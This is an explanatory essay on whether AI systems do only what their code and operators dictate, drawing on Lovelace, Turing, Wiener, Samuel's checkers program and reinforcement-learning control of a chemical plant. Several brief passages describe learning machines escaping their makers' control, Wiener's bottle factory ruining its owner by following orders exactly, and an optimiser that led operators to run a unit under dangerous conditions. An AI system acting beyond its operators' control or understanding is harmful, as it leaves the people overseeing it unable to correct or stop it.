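# Are AI systems tools that can do only what their code and operators determine?

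## What does it mean to say that an AI system does only what it is programmed to do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work that once seemed to need human thought, such as recognising a face, controlling a chemical plant or answering a question in plain English. A common view is that such a system is an appliance that can do only what its programmers and operators put into it. People rely on this view when they argue about who is responsible for a system's errors, whether a machine can be an author, and how much testing a new system needs.

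The linguist Bender (2026) points out that the things people call AI are separate systems built for particular purposes, and she warns that discussions without working definitions "risk incoherence". Here, "AI system" means any program that turns data into predictions, decisions or text, whether its makers chose its internal numbers by hand or used an automatic procedure to find them.

### The claim in its holders' words

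The idea that a machine does only what it is programmed to do goes back to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine. The programmer Arthur Samuel defended it in 1960, and it still has many advocates. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on the website of his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that AI is "a computer program like any other", which runs, takes input, processes it and generates output, and which people own and control. He also calls it a machine that "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will".

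Andreessen compares AI to a toaster to answer the fear that an AI will decide to kill everyone. He argues that something that is not alive has no wants or goals, which is a claim about motives. Whether a program can do something its makers never put into it is a separate question. The toaster comparison fits his own definition of AI less well there, since he describes people using mathematics and code "to teach computers how to understand, synthesize, and generate knowledge".

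In *Models Only Say What They're Told to Say*, the statistician William Briggs (2022) makes a fuller argument, which he means to cover all models. He treats a model as a device for deducing statements about an outcome Y from a set of assumptions X. X includes the equations, the past data, the method for fitting the equations to the data, and even the limits of the computer. Because a researcher chose all of these, Briggs concludes that everything the model produces comes from what the researcher put in. He thinks this is true however complicated the model is and however many people built it. He thinks it is also true of models that use random numbers, because somebody chose the process that generates them.

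Briggs's main example is a Covid-19 forecast from May 2020. The University of Minnesota and the state's health department projected that, with a stay-at-home order running to the end of May, cases would peak on 27 July, with 25,000 deaths possible. Officials then cited such models as evidence that distancing buys time. Briggs objects that the modellers had assumed from the start that distancing reduces deaths, so the output could only repeat the assumption. If they did assume it, he is right that the inference is circular. The peak date is different, though, because the modellers had to run the program to get it. Briggs grants that a complicated model can produce an "unexpected" result, but he attributes the surprise to the "limited intelligence of the model writer" and adds that the result could appear only because somebody built that possibility into the model.

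Briggs applies the same argument to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, which the *Guardian* used to produce an opinion piece. The newspaper's editors assembled the piece from the best parts of eight drafts, and he takes this as another case of getting out what was put in. The editing may well explain why the published article sounded human, but it doesn't explain where the sentences in the drafts came from.

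In 1978 a US commission on copyright and new technology wrote that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is "an inert instrument" and that once a human activates it, it is "capable of doing only what it is directed to do" (the passage is reproduced by Digital Law Online). The commission's work still influences copyright law. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his program, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington also ruled against him, in an opinion by Judge Patricia Millett that the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) dates to 18 March 2025. The law firm Finnegan notes that the court drew on the commission's conclusion that machines cannot be authors, and found that the Copyright Act treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them. The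 Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The judges were interpreting the word "author" in a statute, so they did not need to determine what Thaler's program could do.

Other writers use "tool" in another sense, to mean something that is not an agent. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent and not a tool. She uses "agent" in the philosophical sense, for a being that acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on what it does, and she holds that current machines cannot do this. She also describes AI as a tool that "should remain firmly under human control", a recommendation that would be unnecessary if programs were automatically under human control.

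### Code, parameters and training

An AI system's code is the set of instructions that people wrote, such as "multiply these two numbers, add a third, and show the result". A parameter is a stored number that the instructions use and that shapes the output. In a thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees, the 19 is a parameter. A person chose that number, but in many AI systems no person chooses the parameters. A procedure called training adjusts them automatically to improve a score called the objective. When a lower score is better, engineers usually call it a loss. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the score is called a reward, and higher is better. The operator is the person or organisation that configures, instructs and runs the system, and often had no part in building it.

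Training is easier to follow in a model small enough to work through by hand, such as y = wx, which has a single parameter, w. Suppose the training data is one point, x = 2 and y = 6. The loss is the square of the error, (wx − y)². If w starts at 1, the model predicts 2 instead of 6, so the prediction is off by 4 and the loss is 16.

To reduce the loss, the program needs to know which way to move w. Calculus supplies the answer in the slope of the loss, which is 2x(wx − y), or 8w − 24 for this data point. At w = 1 the slope is −16, and the minus sign means that a larger w would give a smaller loss. The program moves w in that direction by a fixed fraction of the slope, called the step size. With a step size of 0.1, w goes up by 1.6, from 1 to 2.6. Then the program works out the slope again at the new value and takes another step. Engineers call this gradient descent, and the whole of it fits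 in three lines:

```
w = 1
repeat:
    w = w − 0.1 × 2 × x × (w × x − y)
```

| Updates so far | w | Prediction for x = 2 | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.001024 | −0.128 |

Each update cuts the distance between w and 3 to a fifth, so w quickly approaches 3. Neither the number 3 nor the rule "multiply by three" appears in the code, but the trained program very nearly follows that rule for any x. Given 50, it returns almost exactly 150. If the data point were x = 2, y = 10, the same three lines would move w towards 5.

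The code people wrote still matters a great deal. Because somebody chose the form y = wx, the model can only represent a straight line through the origin, however much data it gets. The choice of step size also matters. At 0.3 instead of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, then to 8.488, ending further from 3 after each step.

Briggs addresses this kind of case. He describes a researcher who first makes up a model's parameters, then admits to not knowing the right values and fits them to past observations instead. He says this changes nothing, because the researcher chose the observations, the form of the model and the fitting method. In the example above, a person likewise chose the formula, the data point, the loss and the step size, but nobody chose 3. That difference seems minor here because anyone can divide 6 by 2, so typing in the data point was almost the same as typing in the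 answer. But nobody can work out the values of billions of parameters by looking at a very large dataset.

Language models are systems of that size. Each is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with some simple non-linear steps in between, and the multipliers are parameters like w. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) calls such systems "complex statistical models" that pick up patterns from vast quantities of text. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) describes one training stage, whose objective is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across essentially all the text on the internet. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions. Learned behaviour is behaviour that results from parameters found in this way and for which nobody wrote a rule.

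### Four readings of the claim

"It does only what it is programmed to do" can mean at least four things. All four are true of a toaster with an electronic timer, which shows why people treat them as one claim.

| Reading | What it asserts | The toaster |
|---|---|---|
| Determined | The output follows from the code, the parameters, the inputs and any random draws. | The same bread at the same setting comes out equally brown. |
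| Written | A person wrote the rule that produces the behaviour. | An engineer wrote down how many seconds each dial position stands for. |
| Foreseen | The makers know what the system can do. | The manufacturer could list a toaster's abilities on a postcard. |
| Commanded | The operator's instructions settle what the system does. | Whoever turns the dial to four gets a four. |

The determined reading allows for chance. A language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can bring different answers, but someone who recorded the draws could in principle reproduce the answer. Answers can also vary for other reasons. Randolf Riess, who discussed his work with language models in the process-automation magazine Control, says that even with the settings that minimise randomness it is "almost impossible to get the same answer every time". One known cause is that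 computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a data centre may change the order from one run to the next. The determined reading then has to count such hardware details among the inputs, which is fair, but an operator could not check them at a keyboard.

A system can be determined in this sense without anyone having written the rule behind its behaviour. The one-parameter model is fully determined, but its rule came out of the arithmetic. Briggs could answer that choosing the data and the procedure is a way of writing the rule. People can use the word that way, but "written" then means little more than "determined, after a person set it going", and no longer distinguishes a thermostat from a trained network.

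Writing every symbol of a system does not guarantee that its makers know what it will do. Consider a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, and multiplies the result by 4. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 0.3, gives 0.84, 0.5376, then about 0.9943 and 0.0225. The rule is short and involves no training, but if the starting number changes by one part in a billion, the new sequence loses all resemblance to the old one after about thirty steps. The person who wrote the rule cannot tell the thousandth number by looking at it and needs a computer to calculate it to hundreds of digits. That person does know in advance that every number will stay between 0 and 1, so foresight is a matter of degree. On Briggs's account, the Minnesota modellers knew beforehand which way distancing would push the death toll, but they still had to run the model to get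 a date. Makers may likewise fail to foresee a system's capabilities, meaning what it can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has yet seen it do so.

The commanded reading can be false when all the others are true. When a driver stamps on the pedal of a car with anti-lock brakes, the controller eases the brake on any wheel that is about to lock. The controller's behaviour is determined, and engineers wrote the rule for it and knew exactly what it would do, but the rule overrides the driver's instruction to brake hard. An instruction can also leave much of a system's behaviour unspecified. Riess describes an early use of AI to plan trips, in which the software sent a traveller to a museum in the morning because it was not crowded then, when in fact it was empty because it was closed. No customer would ask for that, but a request for an itinerary leaves nearly every choice open,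 so something other than the request has to determine the result.

The readings therefore need different kinds of evidence. To test whether a system's behaviour is determined, an engineer can rerun the system with everything held fixed and compare the outputs. To find out whether a behaviour is written, someone has to look for the rule in the code. The evidence for foresight is what the makers said a system could do before its users found out, and the evidence for command comes from comparing instructions with the actions that followed. The sections on refinery controllers, weather models and language models apply these tests to systems in use.

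## Does following a program mean that nothing new can come out?

People who think a program can produce nothing new usually start from a passage in Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine. Charles Babbage had designed the Engine to read long sequences of arithmetic operations from punched cards and carry them out. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, Lovelace wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything, and added, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

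On its own, that sentence describes what the Engine can do. In the surrounding lines, Lovelace adds the limit, writing that the Engine cannot anticipate mathematical truths and that its role is to help people use what they already know. Later writers tend to combine the two claims and insert an "only" that she did not write.

Much depends on the word "know", because a person can know how to do a calculation without knowing the answer. Lovelace explained elsewhere in the notes that somebody must know which operations the Engine should go through, but nobody needs to have solved the formula first. One of her examples was the moon's motion, for which astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients. Their results disagreed on the sign of 14, and only 101 of the rest matched exactly. The Engine would avoid arithmetical slips and produce figures the astronomers did not have. She also imagined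 people making up arbitrary rules and getting numbers they would never otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she expected little practical use from that.

### Turing's surprises

Alan Turing, a mathematician who worked with some of the first electronic computers, gave Lovelace two replies in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). His first was that, in his experience, machines surprised him "with great frequency". He admitted that this happened because he would hurriedly assume that the voltage at one point ought to equal the voltage at another, forget that he had assumed it, and then find that the experiment came out differently.

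A critic can accept all of this and still object that surprising someone is not the same as originating something. Turing expected the critic to say that the surprise comes from a "creative mental act" by the person and reflects no credit on the machine. He replied that a person needs the same mental act to find anything surprising, whether it comes from a man, a book or a machine. That is true, but it doesn't show that the machine originated anything. The voltage example rather helps the critic, because surprise can come from the observer's own mistake, as when someone has the wrong date for a friend's birthday and is surprised by the party. Briggs takes the critic's side when he attributes a model's unexpected results to the limits of the modeller.

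Turing had another answer for people who say that a machine can never do anything "really new". He asked who can be certain that his own original work did not grow out of what he was taught, or out of well-known general principles. If original work cannot derive from anything earlier, few people produce it either. This counts against holding machines to a stricter standard than authors, but it does not settle which standard is right.

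Turing's best point is that people expect no surprises from machines because they assume that when a mind grasps a fact, all the consequences of that fact "spring into the mind simultaneously with it". That assumption is false. Working out consequences takes work, and the person who wrote the rules can learn something new from the results.

### Short programs that outrun their authors

The Collatz rule, which the mathematician Lothar Collatz introduced in 1937, shows how simple a program can be and still produce something new. It takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. It then repeats this with each result until it reaches 1.

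```
while n is not 1:
    if n is even:  n = n / 2
    otherwise:     n = 3 × n + 1
```

Starting from 26, the program takes 10 steps and never goes above 40. From 28, it takes 18 steps and peaks at 52. From 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 before coming down. Every value is an exact whole number, so small errors in the starting value cannot explain the difference, though they could in the decimal sequence that began at 0.3.

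Nobody knows whether the program stops for every starting number. Computers have checked every one up to about 2.36 × 10²¹ without finding an exception, but the general claim, known as the Collatz conjecture, remains unproven. A person can therefore write and understand every line of a program and still not know whether it always finishes.

The number 9,232 followed logically as soon as somebody chose the rule and the number 27, so in one sense it was not new. It was new to people, who had to do the steps or have a machine do them to find it. Samuel's defenders can fairly insist on the first sense, but whether a result is new to people matters more to a maker who wants to know in advance what a system will do.

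Perhaps mathematicians will find a cleverer method one day, one that predicts what any program will do. A theorem that goes back to Turing's work in 1936 rules this out. Suppose somebody had written a program called halts, which takes the text of any program and an input for it, and always answers correctly whether that program would eventually stop. Then anyone could use it to write another:

```
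contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):  loop forever
    otherwise:       stop
```

The program contrary takes the text of a program p, uses halts to check whether p would stop when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When contrary is given its own text, it loops forever if halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if halts predicts that it will loop forever. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write a version of halts that is always right. Many other questions about a program's behaviour also have no method that always answers them correctly, such as whether a program will ever print the word "yes". If we take a program that prints nothing and add an instruction to print "yes" when it finishes, the new program prints "yes" only if the original stops. A method that always answered the printing question correctly would therefore answer the halting question too.

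The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still predict particular ones, such as the timer in a toaster. It also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so one could in principle run a program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it would repeat forever. But even a memory of a thousand binary digits has about 10³⁰¹ states, so this could take far too long to be practical.

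People who see only a program's answers are usually less able to predict them than its author is. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not yet tried.

### Machines whose teachers do not know what is inside

In all these cases a person wrote the rule that produced the output, so they still meet Lovelace's condition that somebody knew how to give the order. That condition is harder to apply to machines that learn, the subject of Turing's second reply. He estimated that sixty programmers, each producing a thousand digits a day, might need fifty years to write a program that could hold an adult conversation. He proposed instead writing a simpler program, a "child machine", and teaching it, partly through reward and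 punishment signals that would make it more or less likely to repeat what it had just done.

Turing saw that this sounds paradoxical. If a machine's rules describe completely how it will react, whatever its history, how can learning change them? He answered that the full rules never change, and that learning changes lesser rules with "only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which stays in force while Congress changes the laws made under it. In today's learning systems, the code stays fixed while the parameters change, as w moved towards 3 in the one-parameter model.

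As a result, Turing thought, the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside the machine, even if he can predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given this difference, Turing found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. This reply goes further than the one about surprise, because the teacher knows neither the answer nor the procedure the machine uses to reach it. In 1950, however, it was mostly a forecast. Turing had taught one child machine "a few things", but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

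Ten years later there was a working example, and two well-informed people drew opposite lessons from it. One was Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author of *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* that May, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He wrote that people take this to mean humans can always interfere with a machine, and so dismiss its dangers.

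Wiener based part of his case on machines that learn. A simple game-playing machine gives fixed weights to features such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and chooses the move with the best total. A learning machine reviews past games to find which weights would have correlated with winning. According to Wiener, such machines could clearly beat their own programmers at checkers (draughts) after 10 to 20 hours, and they showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

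The other part was about speed and does not depend on originality. Wiener conceded that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build eventually. But if the machine acts faster than they can follow, they may not understand it until after the damage is done. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner might be bankrupt from unsold bottles before finding out that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

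### Samuel's answer and Samuel's program

Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM and had written the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960, in an article excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, barring the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's own, set down in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

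Yet a year earlier, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) had reported that a computer can learn to play checkers better than its own programmer after 8 or 10 hours of playing time. Whether the two statements are consistent depends on how the program worked.

Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored the positions it could reach. Then it worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the branch with the highest score and its opponent the branch with the lowest. The score was a weighted sum of terms, each measuring one feature of the position, such as the two sides' relative mobility. Samuel supplied 38 candidate terms, of which the program used 16 at a time and kept 22 in reserve. He did not specify how much each term mattered, or even whether a high value was good or bad.

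The program found the weights by comparing its earlier scores with its later ones. Suppose it scored a position at +6, and after the next exchange of moves its look-ahead gave −2. Samuel called this difference, here −8, delta. The earlier position was evidently worse than it had looked, so the terms that had lowered its score probably needed more weight and the terms that had raised it needed less.

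The program used this evidence to change the weights indirectly. For each term it kept a running figure C, between −1 and 1, that recorded how often the term's contribution had matched the sign of delta. After each play it replaced C with C + (s − C)/N, where s was +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and N started at 16 and grew with use up to 256. A single match therefore moved a new term only from 0 to 0.0625. The term with the largest C received the maximum weight, and the others received less, in steps of a power of two. For example, if two terms had figures of 0.6 and 0.24, a ratio of 2.5, the first would get four times the weight of the second. If a term's figure became negative, the program reversed the term's sign and from then on treated as bad what it had treated as good.

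For practice, the program played itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights during the game, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had collected three black marks for losing or falling behind, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero so that it would not stay stuck. In a first series of 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the top weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. By Samuel's averages, about 20 moves in each game led to a change in the scoring, or about 560 changes over the series.

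Play was extremely poor for the first seven games. By the last seven, the program was approaching what people called a "better-than-average player", though Alpha lost five of those seven to Beta. Samuel found that the program learned at a "surprisingly high" rate, but erratically. After he made the procedure more stable, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6 of another 28 games. Its middle game was good but its openings were weak, and after 28 games it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. The program still could not outplay checker masters in 1967, as Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*.

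### What "put in" can mean

Samuel's rule that nothing comes out that has not been put in is correct if it means that what goes in determines what comes out. The final weights followed from his code, the starting settings and the games.

If the claim means that the programmer wrote everything that determines what the program does, it is only partly correct. Samuel wrote the legal moves, the look-ahead, the list of terms and the method for changing weights. He did not write the weights the program used to choose between legal moves, which he described in his abstract as "unknown and unspecified" at the outset. He did not foresee them either. He expected the program to improve, but the speed of its learning surprised him, and he discovered its weakness with two kings by watching it play.

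The commanded reading supports Samuel much more. He fixed one term, the advantage in pieces, by hand and did not let the learning procedure change it, because he regarded it as one of the instructions that defined the task. He explained that with its sign reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at that. He still set the purpose, and he could manually return the program to an earlier state whenever the learning went wrong. Wiener's talk of escape from control claims too much here, because an author who could not have told a program the moves it beat him with may still be able to switch it off.

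Samuel was mostly refuting a claim that Wiener's main argument does not need. Wiener's bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by following his instruction exactly. Still, Samuel never accepted the worry. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments written for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears "largely unjustified". He preferred a Wiener paper from the early 1950s, which held that the dangers of machines come from human stupidity and shortcomings, and he thought this conclusion was still valid although computers had grown far more complex. These comments concern motives, blame and how things had gone by 1981, and they do not revive the idea that programmers know what a learning program will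 come up with.

Samuel's best defence is the phrase about subsidiary intentions, which lets him say that whatever follows from a set of rules belongs to the person who wrote them, even if that person never worked it out. This covers the Collatz program well, since only the rule and a starting number go into it. It also covers the checkers program when it plays only itself, because every game then follows from Samuel's code and settings. But Samuel could not have said what the weights were after game 28 without running the program, so they are his only in the weak sense that 9,232 is Collatz's.

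It also explains less when the rules say only how to learn and the material comes from other people. Samuel built a second version of the program that stored positions from its games with their scores and looked them up later. He had it play many opponents, including several masters, and ran it through games from checkers books, until its tape held about 53,000 positions. He deliberately gave it no standard openings, but it soon learned to imitate master play in the opening. People had supplied everything the program produced, but much of it came from the masters, and none of it was in the rules Samuel wrote.

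Samuel remains responsible for the result in another way, since he chose the learning rule, chose the games and ran the machine. A person can be responsible for a result without having supplied its content. In the version that learned weights, Samuel also restricted the content, because the program could consider only the features on his list of terms and combinations of them. He wanted the program to generate its own terms but had found no satisfactory way to do it. In his 1959 paper, he set aside another approach, training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, as much less efficient. Networks of that general kind start without a list like his, and researchers have since found procedures inside trained ones that no programmer had put there.

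## What fixes the behaviour of a refinery controller?

A refinery heats crude oil and separates it in distillation columns, where heavier and lighter substances condense at different heights. Chemical plants use similar columns to purify their products. The temperature, pressure and liquid level in a column drift as the weather and the feed change, and controllers correct them by moving valves. An engineer chose every number in some of these controllers, while in others the numbers came from measurements on the plant or from training.

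### PID control

The most common method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which Nicolas Minorsky first proposed in 1922, according to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems. Most controllers in the chemical industry are of this type, as Brandner and Lucia (2025) note in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*. A PID controller works from the error e, which is the target minus the measurement, and sets the valve with one formula:

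```
valve = base + KP × e + KI × (sum of e × Δt) + KD × (rate of change of e)
```

The base is the valve position that would hold the plant steady at the target. The proportional term reacts to the current error. The integral term adds up past errors, each multiplied by the time Δt between readings, so a small error that persists will eventually move the valve. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing, and most chemical plants leave it out by setting KD to zero. If KP is 2, KI is 0.1 and a temperature has been 3 degrees too low for 10 minutes, the proportional term opens the valve by 6 points and the integral term by another 3.

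A programmer wrote the formula, and the same code can run on a tank, a furnace or a column. An engineer chooses the three multipliers, called gains. The operator sets the target and can switch the controller off and move the valve by hand.

The code and the gains do not determine what happens in the plant, even though everything described so far fits the idea of an appliance. For example, a controller with only the proportional term might manage a tank whose level is 10 centimetres below target. At each step, it adds enough water to raise the level by K centimetres for every centimetre of error, or drains the same amount if the level is too high. An error of e becomes e − Ke, so each step multiplies the error by (1 − K).

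| K | Error at the start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| 2.5 | 10 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.75 |

The tank level settles when K is 0.5, but when K is 2.5 it swings further from the target each time, until the valve is fully open or the tank overflows. The code is the same in both cases and contains no instruction to make the tank overflow.

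A gain of 0.5 can cause the same runaway as 2.5 if the tank is narrower. In a tank with a fifth of the area, the same water raises the level five times as much, so a gain of 0.5 multiplies the error by 1 − 5 × 0.5, or −1.5, just as 2.5 did in the wide tank. The runaway depends on both the controller and the plant, so someone who knew all the code and the gain, but not the tank's area, could not predict whether it would happen.

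For this reason engineers often set the gains by testing the plant. In a method that John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published in 1942, an engineer raises the gain until the measurement swings steadily up and down. For a controller with only the proportional term, the engineer then uses half that gain. In the wide tank the steady swing occurs at a gain of 2, so the engineer uses a gain of 1, which removes the error in a single step. A person still enters the gain, but its value comes from how the tank responded.

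### Model predictive control

A PID controller can take account of a limit, such as a maximum temperature, only indirectly, through its tuning. Model predictive control (MPC) can do so directly because it uses a model of the plant to compare possible moves before making one. Refineries often place MPC above the PID loops, where it sets their targets. Yokogawa calls this layer advanced process control.

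In many plants the model comes from step tests. An engineer opens a steam valve by one percentage point, leaves it there and records the temperature. Suppose it has risen by 0.2 degrees after one minute, 0.6 after two and 1.0 after three. If the plant responds in proportion, opening the valve by m points will raise the temperature by 0.2m, 0.6m and 1.0m degrees after the same intervals.

Now suppose the column is steady at 5 degrees below target. The controller looks for the m with the lowest cost, where the cost is:

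```
(5 − 0.2m)² + (5 − 0.6m)² + (5 − 1.0m)² + 0.4m²
```

The first three terms penalise the errors the model predicts for the next three minutes, and the last penalises large valve movements, which can upset the plant. The sum is lowest at m = 5. If an engineer has added a constraint that the valve may open by at most 4 points at a time, the best permitted value is m = 4.

A minute later the controller takes a new temperature reading and solves the problem again. If rain has cooled the column, the new plan starts from the colder reading. Real systems plan a sequence of moves for several valves, carry out only the first move, and then solve the problem again. Brandner and Lucia write the general problem as minimising a sum of stage costs and a final cost, subject to the plant model and the constraints.

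In this example, people chose the form of the cost function, the weight of 0.4, the constraint and the solution method. The operator sets the target and usually some of the limits. The coefficients 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 came from a test of the plant, and they affect the controller's behaviour as much as anything the programmer wrote. If the test had shown that the valve had twice the effect, with coefficients of 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0, the same code and cost function would have opened it by 3 points instead of 5.

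Refineries were running software with parameters measured from data long before anyone called such software AI. In *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues note that engineers often build a predictive controller's model from the physics and chemistry of the process instead. They add that this kind of controller can guarantee that a plant stays within its constraints, as far as the model is right. Yokogawa says predictive control does badly in some cases, such as when liquids vaporise suddenly, the raw material changes a lot or the machinery is changed.

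People who work with these systems every day can still find their moves strange. In Control Global's *When AI is, er, artificial* (2022), columnist John Rezabek recalls a console operator, Chaz, who nicknamed a new predictive controller "Spock's Brain" because it moved valves before anything had gone wrong. Rezabek correctly says it was "just doing math". He also describes another type of optimiser that was just doing math too, but whose statistical search for better settings prompted the operators to run a unit under dangerous conditions.

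### How a controller learns a policy

An MPC system optimises while the plant runs, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its optimising beforehand. Training produces a policy, a function that takes the current readings and returns a move. Engineers write a formula for the reward at each moment, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

The words "over time" are important, because the best move now may pay off only later. Most algorithms handle this by estimating the value of each state of the plant:

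```
value of this state = reward now + γ × average value of the next state
```

Here γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. One family of methods then adjusts the policy's parameters in a direction that raises the expected total, much as training adjusted w in the one-parameter model to lower its loss.

Takami and Asahizawa of Yokogawa and Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology tried a method of this general kind on real equipment, as they describe in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (2020). A pump lifts water to the top of three tanks, and the water runs down through the other two. The task was to keep the lowest tank at 30% by moving a valve that feeds the highest, which is awkward because each move takes a while to reach the bottom. Every two seconds the program could change the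 valve by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 points. The reward was:

```
R = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)
```

This reward function gives 3 points at the target level and none when the tank is empty. Some ways of using the valve earn more points than others, although the function doesn't specify how to use it. One policy might fill the tank at full speed and pass through levels of 30, 45 and 40, which earn 3, 1.5 and 2 points. Another might slow down early and pass through 28, 30 and 30, which earn 2.8, 3 and 3. Even with later rewards discounted by a γ of 0.9, the second policy is ahead by 7.93 to 5.97.

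After 30 trials and about four hours of training, the program had learned a policy very like the second. It opened the valve fully soon after the start and began to close it before the water reached 30%. The level settled in 82 seconds, against 208 for a PID controller that the team had tuned by the Ziegler–Nichols method. That method tends to produce overshoot, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. Once settled, the level averaged 29.96% under the PID controller and 31.36% under the learned one. The researchers' choice of inputs also made a large difference. When they gave the program one set of readings per step instead of four, it never held the level steady.

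### Yokogawa's algorithm

The tank experiment used kernel dynamic policy programming. Yokogawa and the Nara institute built on it to create Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), the algorithm they use in plants. Trial and error on real equipment is slow and expensive, so the aim is to learn from few trials without making abrupt changes.

The "dynamic policy programming" part limits how much the policy changes in one update, so that a fluke estimate does little harm. It penalises the distance between the old and new policies, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a simplified version, the new probability of a move is proportional to its old probability times e raised to the move's estimated value. If the policy picks between two moves with equal probability and one has an estimated value 1 point higher, the update raises that move's probability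 to 73%. Without the penalty, the policy would switch to that move entirely. If the next batch of trials gives the same estimates, the probability rises to 88%.

The "kernel" part lets the program estimate values for readings that never came up in training, by comparing them with stored readings and giving the most similar ones the most weight. "Factorial" refers to splitting a large choice into small ones. Ten valves with five possible moves each have 9,765,625 combinations, too many to try, but a program that handles the valves separately has only 50 options to score.

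Zhu, Cui and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018). The plant is a simulated factory that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints, from ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures using Knowledge, Dynamic Simulation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same simulator and describes the features that make it a demanding test, including eight connected sections with recycling loops between them and 36 malfunctions that researchers can switch on, from heavy rain to failed pumps. The group reported in a follow-up, *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), that a faster version of the algorithm learned a stable policy and raised production "without any knowledge of the model".

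That last phrase means that the algorithm did not receive the plant's equations. People had put the equations in the simulator, and the program learned from them by trying moves and collecting rewards. Nobody wrote the resulting policy, although it follows entirely from things people did write, as was also the case when Samuel's checkers program played itself.

### The ENEOS Materials column

The best-documented plant that runs on FKDPP is in Yokkaichi, Japan, and makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned it until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. One distillation column there separates butadiene from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady, protect product quality and use as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. They adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according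 to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored. Plant staff say they had tried and failed to automate the job with PID and advanced process control.

Yokogawa built a simulator of the column and trained the policy on it. Engineers then checked the policy against past and live data and asked veteran operators whether they were happy with its instructions. For six months the program only recommended valve settings, which operators typed in themselves if they agreed. It then moved the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies say that all the product met its specification.

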